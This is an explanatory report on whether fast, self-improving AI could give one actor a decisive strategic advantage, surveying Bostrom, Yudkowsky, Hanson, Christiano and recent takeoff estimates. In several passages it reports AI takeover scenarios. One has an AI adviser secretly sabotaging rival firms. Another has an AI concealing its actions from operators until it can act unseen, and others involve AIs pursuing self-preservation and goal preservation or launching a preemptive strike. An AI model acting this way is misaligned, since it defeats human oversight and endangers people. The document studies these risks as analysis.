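# Decisive Strategic Advantage and Fast AI Takeoff: Could Self-Improving AI Give One Actor Control of the World?

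## What the hypothesis claims

The decisive strategic advantage hypothesis holds that an artificial intelligence able to improve itself could get so far ahead of its rivals, so quickly, that it or whoever controls it could take over the world. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, finds this idea in the background of much current work on AI policy, often unnamed. The hypothesis is as much about speed as about power. If ten countries built the same machine over the same ten years, the world might change enormously without any one actor gaining control of it.

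### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI roughly as capable as a single human across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means an AI that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every domain. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a very high bar for ASI. Such a system would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it would finish perhaps ten times sooner. The comparison fixes the experts' technology at 2010 because people with good enough tools could match an ASI at anything by first building one and then asking it. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, does not qualify because it can only play Go. An ASI may consist of millions of copies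 working in parallel rather than one machine. It would not be omnipotent, because the limits of physics and computation would still apply.

Takeoff is the passage from AGI to ASI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a chapter summary for a reading group, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A slow takeoff leaves time for a parliament to pass laws, while a fast one might be over before anyone outside the project knew it had begun. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely because he expected effort on AI to surge while improvement became easier. Usage has changed since then. Pimpale, thinking of today's large language models, uses "slow" for a takeoff of months to years, which is moderate in Bostrom's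 scheme.

Recursive self-improvement would drive the transition. AI systems would help to build better AI systems, which would then help to build still better ones, with or without human involvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, complain that writers have used the phrase inconsistently. Some definitions would cover almost any technology in human history, while others require AI to do all of the research. The improvement can take several forms. An AI can write better code for its successor or design better chips. It can produce the data from which the next system learns, as AlphaZero did when it taught itself to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level while its underlying design stayed the same. A large group of AIs can also divide the work and specialise, as people do in a firm.

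"Intelligence explosion" has two meanings in this literature. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) used it to mean a chain of events in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise concerns change that comes too fast for existing institutions. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

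A toy calculation shows how far apart these two senses are. Suppose that AI capability, on some agreed measure, takes twelve months to double, and that each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings then take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on. The infinite series adds up to 24 months, so capability would become infinite at the end of the second year. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing. Under ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time and capability never becomes infinite. No real system would follow the series to its end, and Genewein and colleagues note that in nature friction usually bends such curves into an S well before that. But the second to fifth doublings alone would take a little over eleven months, instead of four years at the original pace. That is already an explosion in the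 first sense, even if growth never becomes infinite. This report uses the term only in that sense, to mean AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

### Having the advantage and using it

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages" high enough for an AI to gain "complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala (2018), *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*). The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

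A singleton differs from a decisive strategic advantage in being a state of the world rather than a capacity. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would count, as would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that did nothing except keep the peace.

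A singleton and a decisive strategic advantage can each exist without the other. States might gradually build a singleton because they needed one to stop arms races, even if none of them could ever have conquered the rest. Bostrom even allows for a singleton in the form of a moral code that spreads until everybody enforces it on everybody else. Conversely, an actor might be able to dominate but choose not to. Pimpale offers the early Cold War as a near parallel, when the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them and the Soviet Union did not. Senior officers argued for a preventive war, but Eisenhower balked at the likely number of dead, and the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. The American lead may not have been enough for world domination, since the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry, but the decision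 not to try did not depend on settling that question.

Pimpale prefers to include willingness in the definition, arguing that a weapon its owner would never use hardly gives an advantage. By this definition, a pathogen that killed 99% of humanity might be decisive for a terrorist group but useless to a democracy. This is sensible for forecasting, but it obscures how much would depend on the owner's restraint, which an election or a coup can end. Bostrom's definition makes that dependence clearer because it separates having the ability from using it.

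The actor that gains the advantage could be an AI acting for itself, a company, a faction inside a company or government, or a state. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) finds that people who expect a state to gain control of the world through ASI largely agree with those who expect ASI to end human control altogether about the pace of progress and the power at stake. They disagree about whether the operators can keep the ASI under control. Even a state that won the race might not be safe from its own people, since an engineer who had planted a backdoor in the system could use it to mount what Amadori and colleagues call a "snap coup".

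These holders can be hard to tell apart. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google follows the recommendations of an AI strategy adviser until the company is too powerful for society to stop, while code written by the adviser secretly sabotages other firms' AI projects. The AI then has the advantage in practice, although the company nominally holds it and the AI has officially only given advice.

It is also possible that no one would hold the advantage. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, observes that all the copies of an AI could together be worth far more than the rest of humanity's efforts without amounting to a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties control different copies. A company that sells versions of its system to thousands of customers has, in a sense, put its AI in charge of the world, but the copies act for much of society. Bostrom judged that a single AI agent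 with the advantage would be more likely than a human group to use it to form a singleton, partly because people tend to avoid gambles that large.

Sotala thinks that focusing on world domination leaves out too much, and proposes a weaker notion, the major strategic advantage. This is enough superiority, in technology or otherwise, to threaten human society with a catastrophe, meaning serious damage on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. An AI could have such an advantage without being an ASI. Enough skill in one crucial field, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or the manipulation of people, might suffice, depending on the defences it faces. Such an AI might also strike early. If several AIs are each preparing to take over, every month of preparation raises the chance that another moves first, so an AI with little chance of success may act at once because its chance is shrinking.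 Its attack could kill hundreds of millions of people even if it failed completely as a bid for power, so the world would not be safe merely because nobody could dominate it.

### From Good to Bostrom

The argument starts with the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, which would start an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided the machine was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought such a machine would more probably than not be built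 within the twentieth century. The passage does not discuss rival projects or a race to build the machine first.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge added the idea of a race. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that minds above the human level would create still more intelligent ones on ever shorter time scales, and he expected the first to arrive between 2005 and 2030. He thought bans were pointless because each advance in automation brought such a large economic and military advantage that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else achieved it first. He also rejected Good's reassuring idea that such a machine might be docile, arguing that it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

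Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, took up the idea in 2001 and popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which Cunningham and colleagues think Yudkowsky may also have coined. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* later treated the explosion as reinvestment, with intelligence used to produce more intelligence. Yudkowsky thought a takeoff might last days or even hours, partly because of the kind of AI that people then had in mind. According to Pimpale, Yudkowsky and many contemporaries expected explicitly programmed systems, closer to an old chess engine than to a language model. Such a system could rewrite itself without the long training run needed by the large language models that came instead.

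Bostrom combined Good's idea of an intelligence explosion with Vinge's idea of competition. His 2005 paper on singletons described one as a plausible result if a single agency gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, and *Superintelligence* (2014) called that lead a "decisive strategic advantage". Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) recast the contest as one between the United States and China, and many people in government have encountered the idea in that form.

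### Four links

The hypothesis is a chain of four claims: AI becomes able to do AI research, its improvements make further improvement faster, the process ends in an ASI with broad abilities, and the leader's advantage becomes power that rivals cannot resist. Good's paragraph joins the first three with the word "unquestionably". This is the argument's main weakness, because any claim in the chain can be true even if the next one is false.

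Even if AI could do everything a good AI researcher does, at the same cost, progress could still slow down. Cunningham and colleagues show that fully automating research does not guarantee acceleration if new ideas get harder to find, or if something else that research needs, such as computing power, runs short. Acceleration depends on how strongly each improvement helps produce the next, and this feedback can be very weak. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google's staff, who use Google's search engine while working to improve it. If they spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, making search 10% faster saves only 0.05% of their working time, which would not noticeably speed up the next improvement. AI that does research ought to produce much stronger feedback. Economists use a single number, r, to capture much of what determines whether that feedback is strong enough for progress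 to accelerate. It compares the gains from added research labour with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

Even if the loop does accelerate, it might do so only in a narrow field. An AI could keep getting better at making AI programs more efficient, and at the tests AI researchers measure themselves by, without necessarily getting better at running a factory or negotiating. Cunningham and colleagues build this distinction between narrow and broad capabilities into their models, and they add that efficiency could keep accelerating even if capability itself reached a limit. The outcome would be an AI that is superb at AI research but far short of an ASI.

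Even if one actor builds ASI, whether it can dominate the world also depends on its rivals. Amadori and colleagues set out the argument of those who think domination would follow: once AI drives its own progress, any gap between the leader and the rest can only widen, and a wide enough gap yields weapons that neutralise an opponent's defences at low cost and little risk. Each step can fail. A second project may reach ASI while the first is still building factories, secrets may leak, and a country that has lost the AI race may still have missiles on submarines.

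The claims in this chain are less likely to all be true than any one of them is. If each claim had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true would be about 24%. These figures are only illustrative, and the chance of a takeover could be higher than the chance that the whole chain holds, because a takeover could happen in other ways. Sotala points out that an AI might have the abilities needed to take over the world while falling short of ASI in most other things.

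Those who expect a single winner, most notably Yudkowsky and Bostrom, think that all four links could hold and that the takeoff could be too fast for anyone to catch up. Others also expect very rapid progress, but think that competitors, customers and governments will share in it as it happens, so no project will get far enough ahead to rule the rest. A third group doubts that progress will be so fast, because data, experiments and physical tools limit how quickly even a very intelligent machine can find things out or build them.

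## The case for a fast takeoff that leaves one winner

### Effort and difficulty

Bostrom's case for a fast or moderate takeoff starts from the formula that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make it smarter. The formula is true by definition, as Katja Grace remarks in *Superintelligence 6*, so it supports such a takeoff only when combined with claims about how the two quantities will behave once AI reaches human level.

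Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise in two stages. First, a human-level AI would attract more researchers and more money. Later the project would reach what he called the crossover, after which the AI's own work would contribute more to its improvement than everyone else's. From then on, each improvement would also add to the effort behind the next one.

Suppose human researchers always supply one unit of effort and the AI supplies effort equal to its intelligence, I. Total effort is then 1 + I, and the crossover comes at I = 1. While I is tiny, the humans do nearly all the work and progress is steady. Once I is large, the humans hardly matter and the outcome depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If it rises in proportion to I, it cancels out the growing effort, and the AI gains the same amount of intelligence each month. If it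 halves whenever I doubles, each doubling of intelligence takes half as long as the last, as in the earlier toy calculation.

A fast takeoff therefore needs recalcitrance to be low and not to rise much, and Bostrom gave several reasons why this might happen. A project might have everything ready except one key insight, and leap ahead once it found it. An AI reading at machine speed might get through the whole internet in a short time. Its owners could make it much bigger just by buying more hardware. Bostrom also suspected that people misjudge the distance still to go because they regard every system below human level as stupid. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, repeats a comparison Bostrom took from Yudkowsky, that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. If so,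 an AI that had taken decades to reach the village idiot's level might pass Einstein soon afterwards.

Grace found this part of the case weak. A project can gain only once from having its AI read the internet or from buying hardware it could already afford, and she thought it would probably have done both well before its AI reached human level. Events since 2014 support her. Developers trained today's large language models on much of the internet, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. By the time developers build the first AGI, they will probably have trained it on nearly all the available text, using about as much hardware as they can afford.

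The argument therefore depends mostly on optimisation power. Grace accepted that it would increase. But effort on all sorts of projects increases all the time, and no project comes to contribute as much to its own improvement as the rest of the world does. Bostrom's chapter gave no numbers to show why AI would differ. Grace also looked at renewable energy, where funding in the OECD countries rose steeply in the early 1980s with little effect on measures of technical progress. One example is weak evidence, but it suggests that a surge of interest does not always bring much faster progress.

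### Thinking invested in better thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asks what return a mind gets from using its thinking to improve its ability to think. Humans have reinvested their discoveries in further discoveries since they invented farming, but they have never been able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the procedures their neurons follow. An AI could do the equivalent of all three, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be far steeper than anything in economic history.

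Yudkowsky's evidence that the returns are good comes from human ancestry. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, the later step should have taken far longer. In Bostrom's terms, natural selection applied a fairly steady effort and got fairly steady progress, which suggests that recalcitrance did not climb much over that range. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is also limited because the record stops at humans, and he does not expect engineers to face the same difficulties that evolution did.

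Yudkowsky illustrates why the size of the return matters with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. He chose it because it helps to begin with a simple process, and he does not claim that an AI would resemble a pile of uranium. In a chain reaction, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons, and k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1, and it grows until somebody stops it if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times faster.

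The same k can therefore mean a controllable reactor or a disaster, depending on how long each round takes. For AI, this is the generation time, or how long self-improvement takes to get from one system to its successor. A process that has to wait for new chip factories might need years for each round, while one that only rewrites software could go much faster.

If the equivalent of k for AI is below 1, Yudkowsky expects self-improvement to fizzle out. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance. If intelligence is like that, millions of artificial copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, similarly suggested, in remarks that Brundage quotes, that AI research might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity. If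 k is only slightly above 1, AI joins a world economy that already grows by reinvestment, and growth speeds up gradually, with no single AI contributing more than a small part of it. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson. An explosion requires a k well above 1 and a short generation time.

An AI in this position would start with the easiest gains, by rewriting its own software and buying or stealing access to far more hardware. In Yudkowsky's scenario, by the time those gains ran out, it would be clever enough to work out how proteins fold. It would email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some of which promised delivery within 72 hours, and use the products to build molecular machines and then much faster processors. AlphaFold is now superhuman at predicting protein structures, but Genewein and colleagues class it with AlphaGo as too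 narrow to count as ASI, so the protein step is no longer a good sign of general intelligence. The later steps depend on the speed of laboratories and factories as well as the AI's intelligence.

An AI could start the process without matching Good's ultraintelligent machine. Natural selection cannot write a paper on computer science, yet it produced human minds by brute force, after trying perhaps 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. Human engineers try far fewer designs but choose them far better. Yudkowsky reasons that an AI with design skill between the two might be enough, since it could use each improvement immediately in its search for the next. His middle estimate was that an intelligence explosion would require an AI much more capable than an improved version of 2013's optimising programs, but significantly less capable than a fast von Neumann working on many lines of research at once. Such an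 AI might be very good at computer science but poor at manipulating people, so the explosion could begin while the AI still seemed too limited to be dangerous.

By 2025 Yudkowsky had shifted his emphasis from growth curves to control. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, argues that if any group builds an ASI with methods like today's, everyone will die. The winner would then be the AI, not the people who built it. Adler's review quotes a passage that locates the central difficulty in "the gap between before and after". The AI is at first too weak to kill everybody or to resist attempts to change its goals, but later becomes strong enough to do both. People can test their methods only on the weaker AI, yet those methods have to work the first time on the stronger one. The argument also applies to a slower takeoff, because the AI would still become strong enough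 at some point, but a fast takeoff leaves less time to prepare.

### Four routes from AGI to ASI

When Bostrom and Yudkowsky made these arguments, nobody knew what sort of system might become an AGI. Genewein and colleagues are writing after the arrival of large language models, and much of their case rests on ordinary properties of software. A human expert takes decades to train and cannot be duplicated, whereas an operator can copy an AI with everything it has learnt, then start and stop thousands of copies as the work requires. More computing power lets each copy think faster or follow more lines of thought at once, and current models can already take in several books within seconds.

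Copies of the same AI can also share what they learn, either by exchanging complete records of their experience or by averaging the changes that training makes to their internal settings. Human teams have to share lessons through meetings and memos, which convey less detail. Faster computers help people too, but they help AIs much more, so the AIs' advantage grows as hardware improves. And since today's systems are already superhuman at many things, the first AGI will be too, even if it is only average at the rest.

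Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to ASI, which could all be in use at once. Scaling is the easiest to quantify. Each year, computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5, investment by 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Together these multiply to roughly tenfold annual growth in "effective compute". After ten years at that rate, there would be enough to run ten billion copies of an AI for every copy that runs today, which is more than the number of people on Earth. Even if each copy were only as clever as a person, it would be hard to deny that together they were an ASI.

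Progress could also come from a paradigm shift, such as a new architecture or a training method that learns much more from the same data, though nobody can forecast this with confidence. Another route is a collective of AGIs, organised as an automated company or a market of specialised agents. An AGI chief executive could talk directly to practically every employee and do without most of the management layers that human firms need. The remaining route is recursive improvement.

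The hypothesis relies on recursive improvement much more than on the other pathways. Anyone with enough money can scale up. If two developers both grow tenfold a year and one is six months ahead, it has about three times its rival's effective compute, and a year later it still has about three times as much. A new paradigm could push one project ahead, but rivals can copy the idea once they learn of it. They can also buy computers to run their own collective. With recursive improvement, however, being ahead makes the leader improve faster. Genewein and colleagues single it out as the factor that could in principle make growth faster than exponential. They also think it might stall early, perhaps because nobody can devise good enough tests for systems more capable than their testers, and they do not predict a single winner.

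### Twenty million researchers

Grace wanted some idea of how large the effort would become, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives one. Bengio, a co-author, was sceptical of an intelligence explosion a decade earlier but now takes the possibility seriously.

The estimate uses tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI has enough computing power for running its models to generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. The rest is division:

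10¹³ tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

The estimate is 20 million, but Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million because a day's work might take ten times as many tokens as assumed, or a tenth as many. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

The main assumption is that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems. It might cost far more, since developers often get better answers by running a model longer on each question. The calculation also assumes that the company uses all its computers for research and none to serve customers. But the conclusion can hold even if both assumptions are far off. If an expert-level AI cost a hundred times as much to run, and the company could spare only a tenth of its computers, it would still have 20,000 artificial researchers, several times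 its present staff.

It is much harder to say what they would achieve. Many would duplicate each other's work, and all of them would need computing power to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues consider the opposite case, suggesting that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were a tenth as numerous or worked a tenth as fast. That is plausible, but having ten times as many would not necessarily speed up progress by as much. A restaurant would struggle if it lost nine of its ten cooks, but hiring ninety more would help little if they all had to share the same kitchen.

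These AI researchers would improve the software they run on, and better software would let the same computers run more of them, or cleverer ones, who would improve it again. Chan and colleagues call the result a software-driven intelligence explosion, meaning one that comes from better algorithms, data and code without more computing hardware. They focus on software partly because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas making better chips usually means waiting years for factories. Under full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on r, the returns to research effort, and estimates of r are very uncertain.

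### When the lag is longer than the takeoff

A fast takeoff does not by itself produce one winner, since two companies could each have 20 million artificial researchers. Bostrom argues that the outcome depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the lag between the leading project and the next. If the takeoff lasts a week and the runner-up is three months behind, the leader will have a superintelligence before the runner-up has begun its own takeoff. If it lasts ten years, several projects will be going through it together. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of Bostrom's fifth chapter, a machine that reached strong superintelligence months before any other might have time to deal with potential rivals and establish a singleton.

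Accelerating growth can open the same gap without any sudden jump. The table below compares a leader whose capability doubles in 12, then 6, 3 and 1.5 months with a rival that follows the same curve three months later. Both start near a capability of 1 on an imaginary scale.

| Month | Leader | Rival, three months behind | Leader's multiple of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
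| 18 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 21 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 5.3 | 3 |
| 23.25 | 32 | 6.4 | 5 |

If capability doubled every twelve months, the same three-month lag would always leave the leader about 19% ahead. In the accelerating case, a lead that hardly mattered in the first year becomes a fivefold advantage before the end of the second. But the rival still reaches every level three months after the leader, so the leader's opportunity will soon close unless it acts to stop the rival.

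Yudkowsky thinks even a much smaller lead could be enough. In the most extreme version of his scenario, the nearest competitor is seven days behind when the leader's abilities shoot up, and the leader gets far enough ahead to shut down or confine any competitor it likes. He compares the growth of nations with the evolution of species. Countries seldom leave each other far behind, because knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote, China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at 3%, because China could easily import what others had already discovered. Hominids did leave chimpanzees behind, because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzees.

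For one AI project to pull far ahead, its improvements would have to stay mostly within it, as a species' do, rather than spread to rivals, as a country's often do. Yudkowsky's scenario assumes few leading projects, secret research, and AI designs so different that one project could hardly use another's improvements. There are few leading AI companies today, and they keep much of their work secret. But their models now have a lot in common, so a discovery that leaks from one company may be easy for another to use. In 2013, the rapid progress of open-source chess programs made Yudkowsky take shared growth more seriously, though he still expected the returns on reinvestment to be large enough to outweigh everything else. He imagined an extreme case, which he did not find plausible, in which a trick gave its discoverer superintelligence within five seconds. Even if everyone had worked openly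 until then, a runner-up would be unlikely to find the trick in the same five seconds.

Before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, so Grace infers that the rest of the world must be improving about as fast. If so, the leader can pull away only after its AI has taken over most of the work. When Grace hosted a discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant quoted an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output. A company that went from 2,000 human researchers to 20 million artificial ones would have 10,000 times the research labour, but not necessarily 10,000 times the output. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would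 lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

Some who expect one winner do not think the takeoff has to be so abrupt. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) responds to people who find it unrealistic that one AI would undergo an intelligence explosion all by itself. He argues from historical cases that a slower takeoff could still give one side the advantage. On Bostrom's comparison, this is possible if the lag is also long, but it is harder for the leader, which has to keep its secrets and its lead throughout.

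### Why the leader would use its advantage

A leader with a three-month opportunity might still let it pass, as the United States did when it alone had atomic weapons. Bostrom thought an AI would be less likely to hold back. To illustrate Bostrom's point about risk, a participant in Grace's discussion described a gamble with a 50% chance of world hegemony and a 50% chance of destruction. The American government would probably have refused it, but an AI that cared only about the expected result and could gain control of resources far beyond the Earth might accept.

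Bostrom's broader argument is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that very different final goals lead to some of the same intermediate ones. Brundage lists them as self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming smarter, perfecting technology and acquiring resources. A rival ASI threatens most of these, whatever the leading AI's final goal, so even an AI with kindly aims would have a motive to act against it. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that such an AI could form a singleton just to enforce a few rules, such as a ban on murder or on destroying society, and otherwise leave people alone.

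The leader would also have little reason to share. In an ordinary economy, an inventor does best by selling the invention to as many customers as possible, which is one reason technology spreads. Yudkowsky argues that this would not apply to a discovery powerful enough to give its owner control of everything within a short time. Another AI with different goals might offer a billion dollars for the discovery, but the discoverer could get more by keeping it secret until it had taken control.

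Humans who controlled an ASI might feel the same pressure. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay on a scenario of rapid AI progress, compares their position to that of the United States in 1947, when von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had nuclear weapons. The essay suggests that an ASI might make the choice to strike first easier, because its owner could perhaps replace the rival country's regime without killing anyone. Leaders who would never order a nuclear attack might agree to that, especially if they expected the rival to have its own ASI within months.

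## The case for rapid but shared progress

The economist Robin Hanson also expects machine intelligence to change the world very quickly. He guessed that an economy staffed by software copies of human brains would double its output every week to month. But he expects many firms to produce that growth together, by trading with and copying one another, so that no single project outgrows everyone else. He argued this against Yudkowsky in blog posts in late 2008, which make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson thinks a "foom" is unlikely. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's definition of the term as a local jump in capability, over weeks or hours, that leaves one AI far smarter than anything else.

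### Thousands of small insights

Hanson began with an imaginary firm called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are each good for improving the others. It plans to spend millions on repeated rounds of mutual improvement, selling a few minor patents but keeping everything else to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the firm had even a tiny chance. People have always used tools to make better tools, and the resulting bursts of progress usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts in human history have had a large and lasting effect on the growth of the world economy.

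The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. It had a long head start on the most important technology of its time, but its tools had not made it unusually good at making tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because a useful tool also needs "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

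Yudkowsky attributed Engelbart's failure to weak feedback. A better computer mouse does little to improve the mind of the person designing the next one, whereas an AI that improved its own design would be better at making the next improvement. Engelbart's case is therefore a poor test of full automation but a better test of AI that only assists human researchers, where his failure supports Hanson's view.

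When the two men debated in person in 2011, Hanson compared AI with three great past accelerations, which he attributes to whatever first set humans apart (perhaps language), farming and industry. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely because the two groups had little to trade and few ways to copy each other. Farming spread about half through farmers taking over land and half through neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh gained something from industrialising early but did not take over the world. Northern Europe came closer, though its regions depended on one another. Hanson thinks the pioneers' share shrank mainly because information leaked more easily with each acceleration.

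Three events are a small sample, and in the latest a handful of European states did come to rule much of the world. Hanson's explanation is more useful than the trend. He listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap is wide if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It is narrow if competitors buy from one another, can see what the others are doing, and share enough standards to use what they see. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list but disagreed about which conditions would apply to AI. He thought the most important would be how quickly a project could turn its output into a better version of itself.

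They also disagreed about whether AI projects could use one another's improvements. Yudkowsky assumed they hardly could, partly because two AIs that each saw an apple for the first time would form the concept in what amounted to different languages. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many forms and then converge on common standards, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share improvements. The similarity of today's leading models supports him. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways rather than a few big ones, although much of the difference came from far more computing power.

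In the same post, however, Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. That approach has since worked far better than he thought possible. He was more accurate in the comments, where he added that an AI would have to inherit big chunks of what humans already know. Language models acquired that knowledge by training on human writing, and any company with enough text and computers can do the same.

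### Weaker versions come first

Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Paul Christiano as taking up the "gradualist torch" in 2018, although Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power.

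If both premises are true, the first ASI will face companies and armies that, unlike those of 2018, already use systems nearly as good, and governments that have had some time to react. It might have no decisive advantage over them, even if it could have conquered the world of ten years earlier.

Christiano turned this into a test. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. The research group AI Impacts used the test to ask whether a faster takeoff would be historically unprecedented.

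World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years takes annual growth of about 19%. Suppose growth rose from 3% to 8%, 15%, 25% and 35% in successive years, and then to 100%. Output would slightly more than double in the four years before the final year, so this takeoff would count as slow, even though growth would have risen from 3% to 100% within five years. If growth in those four years had instead been 3%, 3%, 5% and 30%, output would have risen by only 45% before the year in which it doubled, and the takeoff would count as fast.

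"Slow" is a misleading name for the takeoff Christiano describes. He argues that it means AI has a larger impact sooner, because weaker systems are already transforming the economy before ASI exists. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander's account of a forecast by Tom Davidson, compares such a takeoff to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep. In Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, which is time for only one law if a government takes two years to pass each. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

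Replying to Christiano's essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepted that powerful AI will have precursors but denied that their effects must be proportionate. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower. AlphaGo added little to earlier AI technology but still broke the trend in Go performance. Yudkowsky also argued that an AI's behaviour might change abruptly at some level of skill. For example, an AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would have reason to wait until it could hide all of them before acting.

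Yudkowsky's main example is the chimpanzee, which has perhaps 95% of the human brain's design but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness. Engineers will try to make every AI as useful as they can, so usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replies that a small change to an ape's brain still opened up many new fields at once, and AI developers might find something similar.

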